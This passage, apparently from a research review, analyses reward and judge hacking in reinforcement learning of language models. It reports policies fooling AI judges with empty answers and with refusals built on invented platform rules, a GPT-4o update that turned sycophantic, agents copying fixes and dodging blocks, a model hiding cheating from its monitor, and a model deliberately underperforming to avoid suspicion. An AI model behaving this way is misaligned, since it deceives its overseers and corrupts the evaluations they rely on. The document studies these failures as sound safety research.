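Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 sampled answers belonged to any of the 14 kinds of empty answer, so Lyu and colleagues planted them. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of these with each kind of empty answer. They rotated the amounts across three versions of the policy, so that every kind appeared once at each level. This separates how often the policy gives each kind of answer from how easily that kind fools the judge, which might go together in ordinary training.

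The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Of these, 24 paired each of four judges with each of three versions of the policy, once on hard problems and once on easy ones. Nine more runs used only hard problems and three other judges, held back to test whether the results carried over. The last three runs used policies without planted answers. Lyu and colleagues ran evaluations every ten steps, and counted a kind of answer as exploited when wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

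Policies exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12, exposure correctly predicted which flaw they would exploit first. The table compares these predictions with predictions from only one of exposure's two factors. It also includes two smaller sets of runs for which Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance.

| Prediction based on | 12 main runs with exploitation | 6 runs with two kinds planted | 4 runs with one kind blocked |
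|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 right | 6 right | 3 right |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 right | 2 right | 0 right |
| How often the policy gives the answer | 2 right | 4 right | 2 right |

In five of the 12 main runs, the policy first exploited a flaw that was neither the one that fooled the judge most often nor the one it produced most often. The two smaller sets are a harder test of the simpler predictions, because Lyu and colleagues chose cases where exposure disagreed with at least one of those predictions. The planting is also less artificial in these sets, because in the six runs with two kinds of planted answers, those answers made up only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, compared with about a quarter in the main runs.

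Exposure also gives a rough forecast of when exploitation starts. From the main runs, Lyu and colleagues fitted a curve that is close to

first step of exploitation ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

For an exposure of 4.1, exploitation is predicted to begin at about step 66. The 90% range runs from about half to nearly twice the predicted step. In all nine additional runs where exposure correctly identified the flaw, exploitation began within the predicted range.

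A developer can calculate exposure before training by sampling the policy a few thousand times and testing the judge on each kind of answer. The result supports one part of Turner's objection, that training can't reinforce a mistake the policy never produces. Developers would have to recalculate exposure for each new policy.

### Hard problems and the choice of judge

Policies exploited flaws only on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which the untrained policy solved five to seven times in eight, no policy exploited any flaw, even at an exposure of 9.4.

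GRPO's advantage formula may explain this difference. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of all answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted answer's advantage was about 2.6 times larger on the hard problems. An empty answer that the judge accepts half the time does better than the policy's average attempt on hard problems, so training favours it, but it does worse than average on easy problems, where training makes it rarer. Developers have good reasons to train on problems that a policy can't yet solve reliably, but those are also the problems where fooling the judge brings the largest advantage. However, the hard and easy sets came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

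Some judges were much easier to exploit than others. No policy exploited the judge that gives its verdict without reasoning, and that judge accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 0.4% of problems. Policies exploited Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge in all three hard runs, but exploited the judge it was made from in only one. Yet the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%. These results agree with Huang and colleagues' own training runs. But the two judges had different prompts, and only the fine-tuned one saw the question, so fine-tuning may not be the only cause of the difference.

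Newer judges were not always better. A Qwen3.6 model released in 2026 rejected nearly every kind of empty answer, but accepted one of the simplest on 85% of problems. A Qwen3.8 model accepted each kind on at most 1.5% of problems. Lyu and colleagues didn't train against it because they expected no exploitation within 300 steps.

Blocking a known flaw gave little protection. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the kind of answer the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited a different kind only 10 or 20 steps later than before. In two other runs, they blocked the kind that fooled the judge most often, and the policy exploited the same flaw as it had without the block. This is a problem for the updated-grader claim if updating means patching one flaw at a time. A broader update that lowers the exposure of many flaws at once might do much better.

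Exposure predicts only which flaw comes first. In three of the six runs with two planted kinds of flaw, the second kind replaced the first, and each time the judge accepted the second kind more often. Once the first kind makes up most of the answers in a group, its acceptance rate becomes the average that other answers have to beat, so a kind that fools the judge more reliably can replace it.

Lyu and colleagues studied one small policy, short runs and 14 known kinds of empty answer. A larger policy might find flaws that their detectors don't recognize. Because the policy's size never changed, the runs also can't show whether the speed of judge hacking depends on the judge's own quality or on the capability gap between judge and policy. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) examines that question.

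The planted answers are the most important limitation. None of the three policies without them exploited a flaw in 300 steps, but this is weak evidence about longer runs. Even if a judge accepted every empty answer from the untrained policy, the exposure would be below 0.03, and exploitation would start at around step 10,000 according to the fitted curve. That is far outside the data, so the number is only illustrative. Zhao and colleagues' and Huang and colleagues' policies learned to give empty answers that nobody had planted, and Huang and colleagues' policy did so after about 450 iterations. Lyu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in which reward hacking in about 1% of the fine-tuning examples was enough for the behaviour to reappear during reinforcement learning. Developers often fine-tune on text from other models, so they might plant such answers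 by accident.

### Judges that reason before grading

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied tasks such as essay writing, which have no final answer to check as mathematics problems do. They used Gao and colleagues' design but replaced the gold reward model with a gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored each answer from 0 to 9.

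Liu and colleagues trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models, to reproduce about 164,000 of these scores. Some judges gave a score directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, and then with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues used both kinds of judge to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

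With judges that didn't use reasoning, the policies' gold scores followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and led to a higher peak gold score, but even the one with 14 billion parameters didn't prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty.

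With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Taken alone, these scores would be impressive evidence that a fixed grader can stay accurate through long training.

In one answer that Liu and colleagues read, a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B refused to write an essay on personal habits, claiming that the platform's rules forbade it. The policy then generated text that seemed to mark the end of the answer, followed by praise for the refusal and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had requested. All 100 answers that the researchers inspected used this strategy. The researchers added warnings about it to the gold judge's instructions and reworded them several times, but the judge still gave these answers high scores.

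The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answer with one from a standard model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy won about 90% of comparisons in creative writing, compared with 85% for Gemini 2.5. The other two policies, based on Qwen models, scored lower on the benchmark.

The training judge and the gold judge made the same mistake, so the gold score rose as the answers became useless. Some of the slow improvement in the first 700 steps may have been real, but Liu and colleagues report no human ratings that could test this. A short run can prove little, since a test that ended at step 300 would have missed the sudden rise and probably the strategy behind it.

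Imitating the gold judge's reasoning seems to have been essential. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, the policies' gold scores fell as they had with the judges that didn't reason. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens before grading also led to higher gold scores than judges that wrote about 40. Liu and colleagues are right that reasoning judges are more effective at raising the gold score, but the imitation may also have passed on the gold judge's blind spots. If so, a policy that learned to fool the small judge would also fool the gold judge. The experiment can't distinguish this from real improvement, because both would raise gold scores.

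Static tests did not predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the largest judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the smaller of the two main reasoning judges scored 85.9. Yet gold scores fell in training against the first judge and rose in training against the second.

### Rubrics

Liu and colleagues also had the gold judge write a rubric for each prompt, and gave these rubrics to a 14-billion-parameter judge that graded without reasoning. Before any fine-tuning, the rubrics raised its agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 60.9. After fine-tuning, they raised it only from 87.8 to 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge. Policies trained against this judge still earned high rewards while their gold scores fell. *Rubric Dropout* had shown a similar decline in medicine and science.

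A rubric's usefulness is limited by how well the judge can check its criteria. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, using coded rewards that checked for keywords from a reference answer. They then added a reward for citing visual evidence, also checked by keywords. With this addition, the share of the smallest policy's answers that a large AI judge classed as reward hacking rose from 25.5% to 27.7% on clear-cut questions and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous ones. The policy could earn the extra reward by mentioning objects without properly processing the image.

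On a separate task with charts, Yao and colleagues found less reward hacking when they used an AI judge to check the evidence during training than when they used keywords. This is encouraging, but the judge was the same model they used as the standard of correctness in their image experiments. A fairer comparison would use people, or at least an unrelated judge, to check whether the policy's descriptions matched the charts.

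## What developers have observed when training reasoning models

Most of the policies in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and researchers trained them to study failures. AI companies train much larger policies for products and sometimes publish what went wrong. Many of their reports are about reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer.

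Such a report can prove that a failure occurs in real training. If it includes the policy's reasoning or a comparison run, it can also help to explain how the failure came about. It can't show how often failures occur, because companies choose what to publish. A company whose reward model held up has little to write about, and one whose reward model failed may prefer to keep quiet. (Tests that set many released models the same tasks do give rates.)

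The best-known reports are about tests written in code, so they are only indirect evidence about learned reward models. Reports on learned graders are the most relevant, but they are fewer, partly because some developers avoid learned graders for reasoning tasks.

### DeepSeek's choice of rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained two reasoning models and explains its choice of rewards. For the first model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek used only rewards computed by code. Half of the reward depended on whether the answer was correct, for example whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known answer or whether a program passed its test cases. The other half depended on whether the model put its reasoning between the required tags.

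DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million answers in all. The model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The developers say they left out learned reward models because they had observed policies exploiting them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. The first reason counts against the fixed-grader claim. The second is a practical objection to the updated-grader claim, since a company may decide that repeated updates aren't worth the computing power and added complexity, even if they would work.

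DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether a step was right. They said AI labels for the steps might be poor, and people can't label enough steps by hand. They also said that a learned model of this kind "inevitably leads to reward hacking". They cite Gao and colleagues' experiments with a simulated true reward, which support that claim much less strongly than a measurement from DeepSeek's own training would.

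The KL penalty did little to limit how far R1-Zero could move from its starting model. Its weight was only 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to changes since the last replacement. These settings make sense with a grader that rarely errs. With a learned reward model, they would have given the policy a lot of room to reach answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

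For the second model, R1, DeepSeek also needed a reward for requests such as writing, which have no known answer. It trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3, judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length. These steps reduce two common biases, towards answers in a particular position and towards longer answers. The labels came from V3 rather than people, so the reward model could still inherit any other bias in V3's judgements. DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for safety on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe.

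R1's last stage of reinforcement learning took 1,700 steps, and the developers used these two reward models only in the final 400. They had found that longer use might lead the policy to exploit the preference reward. As evidence, they show a training run in which the reward from the helpfulness model kept rising while the policy got worse at problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website.

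This looks like the divergence between proxy and gold scores in the simulated experiments, but Codeforces doesn't measure helpfulness. The reward model was trained on questions that need no extended reasoning, and it scored only the final summary of each answer. The policy may therefore have lost programming skill while its answers to ordinary requests stayed good or even improved. DeepSeek also used a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. In a test on a smaller model, that reward slightly lowered performance on a coding benchmark, but the developers kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read. They report no human ratings from the run with the falling Codeforces scores and no comparison run without the helpfulness reward. The run is therefore good evidence that too much training on a learned reward damaged the model, but weaker evidence that the reward model had stopped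 measuring helpfulness accurately.

The last stage seems to have gone well with the shorter schedule. The table gives scores from before and after that stage, as reported in the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

| Benchmark | What grades the answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | AI judge | 62.1 | 87.6 |
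| Arena-Hard (general requests) | AI judge | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval (required formats) | Coded test | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Codeforces rating | Coded test | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AIME 2024 | Known answer | 78.1 | 79.8 |

The gains with AI judges may be partly misleading. V3 labelled the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so training pushed the policy towards one language model's preferences, and another model later graded it under almost the same instructions. The other rows are more convincing evidence that the stage did no general harm, although accuracy on factual questions in Chinese fell from 66.9% to 63.7%. The coded rewards continued throughout the stage, so we can't tell how much of any gain came from the reward models.

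This case supports the limited-optimization claim. DeepSeek found a limit by checking against a measure independent of the reward model, stopped in time and released a useful model. However, the limit was tight, as R1-Zero trained on coded rewards for 26 times as many steps as R1 trained on preference rewards. The check was also narrow, since a programming benchmark wouldn't show whether the policy's essays had become worse.

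The developers say that reliable reward models are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on these tasks remains an open problem. For these tasks they used supervised examples and only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. If other companies are equally cautious, very long training against learned reward models is rare, and the lack of reported severe failures doesn't show that the reward models would have stayed accurate under such training.

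DeepSeek's developers consider AI judges robust against reward hacking when they compare a short answer with a known one. Zhao and colleagues also gave their judge the known answer in its prompt, but their policy still collapsed into empty answers. DeepSeek's experience shows that this kind of judge can work, but a developer would need to test the particular judge and prompt.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

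OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of how a change in rewards went wrong in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, although GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with OpenAI's written rules for its models, and liked by users. The April update included the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes meant to make better use of users' past conversations and of newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

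In a hypothetical example, the original reward scores an honest answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison by 0.25 points in favour of the flattering answer. The honest answer still leads by 0.35 points after any one change and by 0.10 after any two, but the flattering answer leads by 0.15 after all three. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would have found no reversal.

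OpenAI has not published its actual weights, or results from training runs that left out one change at a time. Its explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up signal rather than the other changes. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The tests before release missed the problem partly because none of the required ones measured sycophancy. OpenAI's standard benchmarks covered mathematics, coding and general chat, and its safety tests were mostly about malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those to the old one, using measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. The trial therefore treated users' approval as success, as the new reward signal did, so a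 model that had learned to please users was likely to pass.

The expert testers were the only independent check that gave a warning, though nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favorable user data, and it released the update.

The result fits what Wen and colleagues found with paid evaluators, whose approval rose much faster than the correctness of the answers. OpenAI's case shows that this can also happen in a product with hundreds of millions of users, even when the approval signal is only one part of the reward.

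OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday, it could see from early use and user feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. This episode gives mixed support to the updated-grader claim. The update made the reward worse and the tests didn't catch the mistake, but OpenAI reversed it within days because people could recognize flattery. They would have had more trouble recognizing a subtle error in a long technical argument.

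OpenAI's first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. OpenAI later added sycophancy to its pre-release tests and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when they were hard to measure. The new test should catch a repeat of this failure, but to catch a bias that nobody has thought to measure, OpenAI will still depend on testers' impressions, which it says it will now take more seriously.

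### Exploits of coded tests

Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking separates policies that exploit surface features of an answer, such as a flattering tone, from those that exploit the environment, for instance by rewriting tests. Most reports about coding agents describe exploits of the environment.

*Maco-RL* (2026) describes several simple cases involving a coding agent. On one task, the model was asked to repair a fault in Django, a widely used software package. It searched the project's saved history, found a programmer's earlier repair, and copied it. On another task, it copied a finished version of the program from a folder left over from an earlier build. It did this in both training and evaluations. The developers then deleted the project histories and leftover copies, and isolated the test files so that the model couldn't change them.

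The tests in these cases correctly showed that the code worked, but they didn't measure whether the model had written it. The developers could fix this by removing files. That fix isn't available for a reward model that overrates confident prose.

Blocking one way of gaming the reward may also lead a policy to find another. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions that when the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a code-hosting website, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues blocked one kind of empty answer, their policy switched to another.

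Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a reasoning model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and often wrote down what it was about to do. In one passage that MIRI reprints, the model wrote about reading a value out of the test itself, then added, "This hack can satisfy the test." Baker and colleagues had a second language model read this reasoning, and it was good at catching the cheating. But when they made its judgments part of the reward and optimized heavily, the reasoning model learned to cheat without writing down what it was going to do.

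This result is more relevant to learned graders than most reports about coding are, because the AI judge that read the reasoning was accurate until the policy trained against it, while the coded tests had gaps from the start. A developer can keep the judge accurate by leaving it out of the reward, but can then use it only to detect cheating, not to train the policy to stop.

Researchers outside the large companies have deliberately built flawed environments, which lets them include controls that production runs lack. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an environment that contains 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a correct program fails. A policy can pass by stopping the program before any test runs, or by recognizing the test's inputs and returning the expected outputs. The researchers also trained models in a version that blocks both methods. Comparing the two groups separates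 the effects of learning to cheat from the effects of reinforcement learning on programming problems.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* uses four artificial games, each with a different weakness. The weaknesses include an imperfect measure of success, a reward the model can tamper with, and letting the model evaluate itself. Models often learned to exploit the weaknesses without being told to. Such experiments confirm that RL training can produce this behaviour, but the researchers added the weaknesses deliberately, so the results can't show how many a typical company's environments contain.

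### Does cheating spread?

When a policy learns to cheat on programming tests, the damage might be limited to those tests. The problem would be much more serious if the policy also became less honest elsewhere, because a flawed grader in one area could undo good training in another.

Researchers had already seen a similar effect outside reinforcement learning. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then suggested that a bored user try random expired medications, and it proposed making money through theft and violence. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations.

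In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can have the same effect. Their models learned to cheat in programming environments that Anthropic had used in its real training, and then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Before training, the researchers gave the models information about possible exploits, in some cases as hints in the instructions, which raised what Lyu and colleagues call the exposure of those exploits. The study is therefore good evidence about what happens after a model learns to cheat, but it provides little evidence about how soon a model would learn to cheat without hints.

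Golechha, Black and Bloom studied the same effect at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, without using a company's private environments. They published their code and some of their trained models, so other researchers can check their result in ways they can't check Anthropic's.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found less misbehaviour when they told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour comes partly from the model learning to do things it has been told not to do. *Shallow Beliefs* tried to get the same benefit by first training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, so training on general statements about cheating may not have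 the same effect as permission in the task itself.

The question became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while working on a benchmark task. The incident drew attention to training on automatically graded tasks. Many of these tasks seemed to be malformed or impossible, and so mainly taught models to cheat and hack.

Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic responded in August 2026 by training a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, according to Astral Codex Ten. They called the result Hacker Opus and compared it with the ordinary Opus model on both graded tasks and requests unrelated to grading.

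Hacker Opus cheated on many kinds of graded task, including a simulation of the conditions in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. On requests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than ordinary Opus. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and refused to escape onto the internet when somebody encouraged it to. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

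If the damage from bad graders stays within graded tasks, as this result may suggest, a company can make mistakes in its programming environments without making its chatbot dangerous to ordinary users. Astral Codex Ten describes it as surprising that the damage wouldn't spread, because the skills that models learn in such environments do carry over to ordinary use. The blog suggests that the model may treat cheating as part of passing its training, and so doesn't learn that it is generally malicious. Evans and colleagues had similarly found that a model could write insecure code for a cybersecurity class without becoming malicious elsewhere.

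The other reading is that a model learned to exceed its usual limits whenever its input suggests that its work will be graded. That would be a serious problem for proposals such as recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems grade much of other AI systems' work. An AI system that does alignment research for Leike would also have its work graded. The separation between graded and ungraded tasks can reassure a chatbot user, but it is much less reassuring for a developer who wants to use graders to supervise stronger systems.

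The writer Nostalgebraist has a theory that would explain the separation. He suspects that reflexes, such as a habit of writing like an advertisement, carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, but that plans with many steps do not. His evidence is mostly his own experience with models that cheat on benchmarks but have never tried to deceive him in a comparable way. The hypothesis is useful, but a single user would probably not notice a successful deception.

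John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on the gold-model experiments, instead thinks, as Astral Codex Ten understands him, that models can hack automated graders outright but can only flatter or partly game graders that use rubrics, and that they treat people more like rubric graders. If he is right, training on learned graders should produce subtler misbehaviour than training on coded tests. Liu and colleagues' experiment is a counterexample to a strict version of this view, because AI judges gave high scores to their policy's refusals, which are as complete a failure as exiting a program before its tests run.

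Anthropic also reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and found no single root cause. A pattern of biased reasoning had become less common from one released model to the next, and Anthropic hypothesises that updated training environments caused this. If so, that would support the updated-grader claim. But Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed such severe misbehaviour. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, and reports that reducing reward hacking is getting harder.

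### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Turner objected to the theory of overoptimization on the grounds that a policy can earn high rewards without representing its grader at all. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a grader. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research have tested whether a more recent reasoning model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards.

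Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this behaviour reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that serves the developers and a model that serves the grader do the same thing when the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore had to make the model believe that the grader and the developers disagree. Stating this in the prompt might not work, since the model could disbelieve it or recognize it as a test.

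Instead, they fine-tuned the model on artificial news articles, textbooks and academic papers written as if the disagreement were real. They made two copies of the model. The first trained on documents in which graders reward one feature of an answer and another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

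grader gap = rate of the feature in the first copy − rate in the second copy

One of the features was the use of list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python. If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other party would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero. The comparison also controls for the possibility that any model uses list comprehensions more often after reading thousands of documents about them, since this may happen but would affect both copies about equally.

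*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to several checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from a training run meant to increase capabilities, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three features of programming style, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular rather than to authorities in general.

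Programming style is harmless, so the researchers ran the same comparison with honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete its task without it. After training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time. With those two preferences swapped, the rate was 9%. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

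Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so the margin of sampling error is about 7 points on the early gap of 16 points and about 5 points on the late gap of 78. The gap grew by far more than sampling error could explain. The results also replicated on a second evaluation, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the 87% rate before it saw any documents, and the documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it much more honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents also made honesty more prominent in general, because both made the early checkpoint break its promise less often. The result is still worrying, but it is better evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on the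 grader than that new beliefs made an honest model dishonest.

The method passed two reasonable checks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. That version's average gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less for a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this version had learned to cheat less strongly. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks each model's gaps were in favour of the party it had been trained to please.

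Some checkpoints wrote openly about graders. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. The researchers chose such examples because they were striking. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of cases and chose an action that targeted the grader in 39% to 42%. Because of that design, the figures are a poor guide to ordinary use.

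Anthropic has found related signs in its models. Højmark and colleagues cite a report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. They also cite a case in which a model in Anthropic's Mythos series accessed the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

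These findings weaken Turner's objection for models like o3. He was right that high rewards don't have to produce a policy that thinks about its grader, but in this training run they increasingly did. However, the researchers supplied the beliefs in the experiment, and those beliefs were simple. To exploit a learned reward model in the same way, a policy would have to discover the reward model's errors, or at least guess them from what it knows about such models. The experiment shows that a policy would act on this knowledge if it had it, but not how often policies acquire it.

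Reward-seeking also makes the updated-grader claim harder to test. Suppose a developer finds that a policy lies, corrects the grader and trains again. The policy may become honest, or it may learn that the new grader penalizes lying in situations like the ones in training. Either way, its scores would be the same. In earlier work by Schoen and colleagues (2025), alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Højmark and colleagues cite this as preliminary evidence that the problem matters in practice.

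## Comparisons across weaker and stronger policies

Most of the experiments above held the policy's ability fixed and varied how long or how hard it trained. Plans to supervise much stronger systems depend on whether a more capable policy exploits the same grader more. If it does, good results with today's policies are poor evidence about later ones, and developers have to keep improving their graders to keep supervision as reliable as it is now. If it doesn't, one accurate grader might serve several generations of policies.

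### Two early results

In 2022, Gao and colleagues optimized two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimize sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger policy gained less because its answers were better to begin with. Wang points out that Gao and colleagues noted a conflict with other, internal findings.

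*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports a less comforting result from agents in simulated environments. In one, an agent drives a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward is for a short average journey time, but the agent earns reward for the average speed of all the cars. Smaller neural networks learned to merge. Larger ones learned to stop on the ramp, which raised the average speed because merging slows down the many cars already on the highway. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition.

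These results are compatible because the settings differ. The highway reward has one large flaw, which an agent can exploit only once it can find the right manoeuvre. A small learned proxy has many errors, and any fluent policy will encounter some of them. Gao and colleagues also compared policies at equal KL, which separates ability from optimization pressure, whereas Pan and colleagues compared agents' behaviour after training. Finally, comparing two policies, one five times the size of the other, can't reveal a threshold above both.

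### Two policies and eight judges

Wang ran a more systematic comparison in October 2026, with AI judges in place of a reward model. He trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger one 61%. He trained the policies against eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 combinations.

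Each judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and had to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. The more strongly the judge leaned towards "Yes", the higher the reward. Training used GRPO without a KL penalty, on 64 answers per step for 150 to 250 steps.

To compare judges that start with different false-positive rates, Wang calculates a fooled fraction:

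fooled fraction = (current false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 36% of the larger policy's wrong answers at first and 78% later, so its fooled fraction is (0.78 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.66. A value of 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table covers the four judges that Wang paired with both policies.

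| Judge | Policy | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Share accepted, start → step 150 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Step at which it reached 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 0.98 | 14 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 0.97 | 17 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 0.83 | 19 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% | 0.80 | 34 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 0.82 | 17 |
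| Qwen 3B | 1.5B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 0.65 | 23 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 0.37 | 49 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 0.41 | 45 |

The judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points, about the size of the sampling error, in any of the 12 combinations. This is worse than the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, because stopping early would not have preserved any detectable gain.

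The policies wrote well-organized arithmetic rather than gibberish or empty answers, and a developer skimming the training logs would have seen that arithmetic with rising scores. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly calculated 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the largest Qwen judge accepted the solution.

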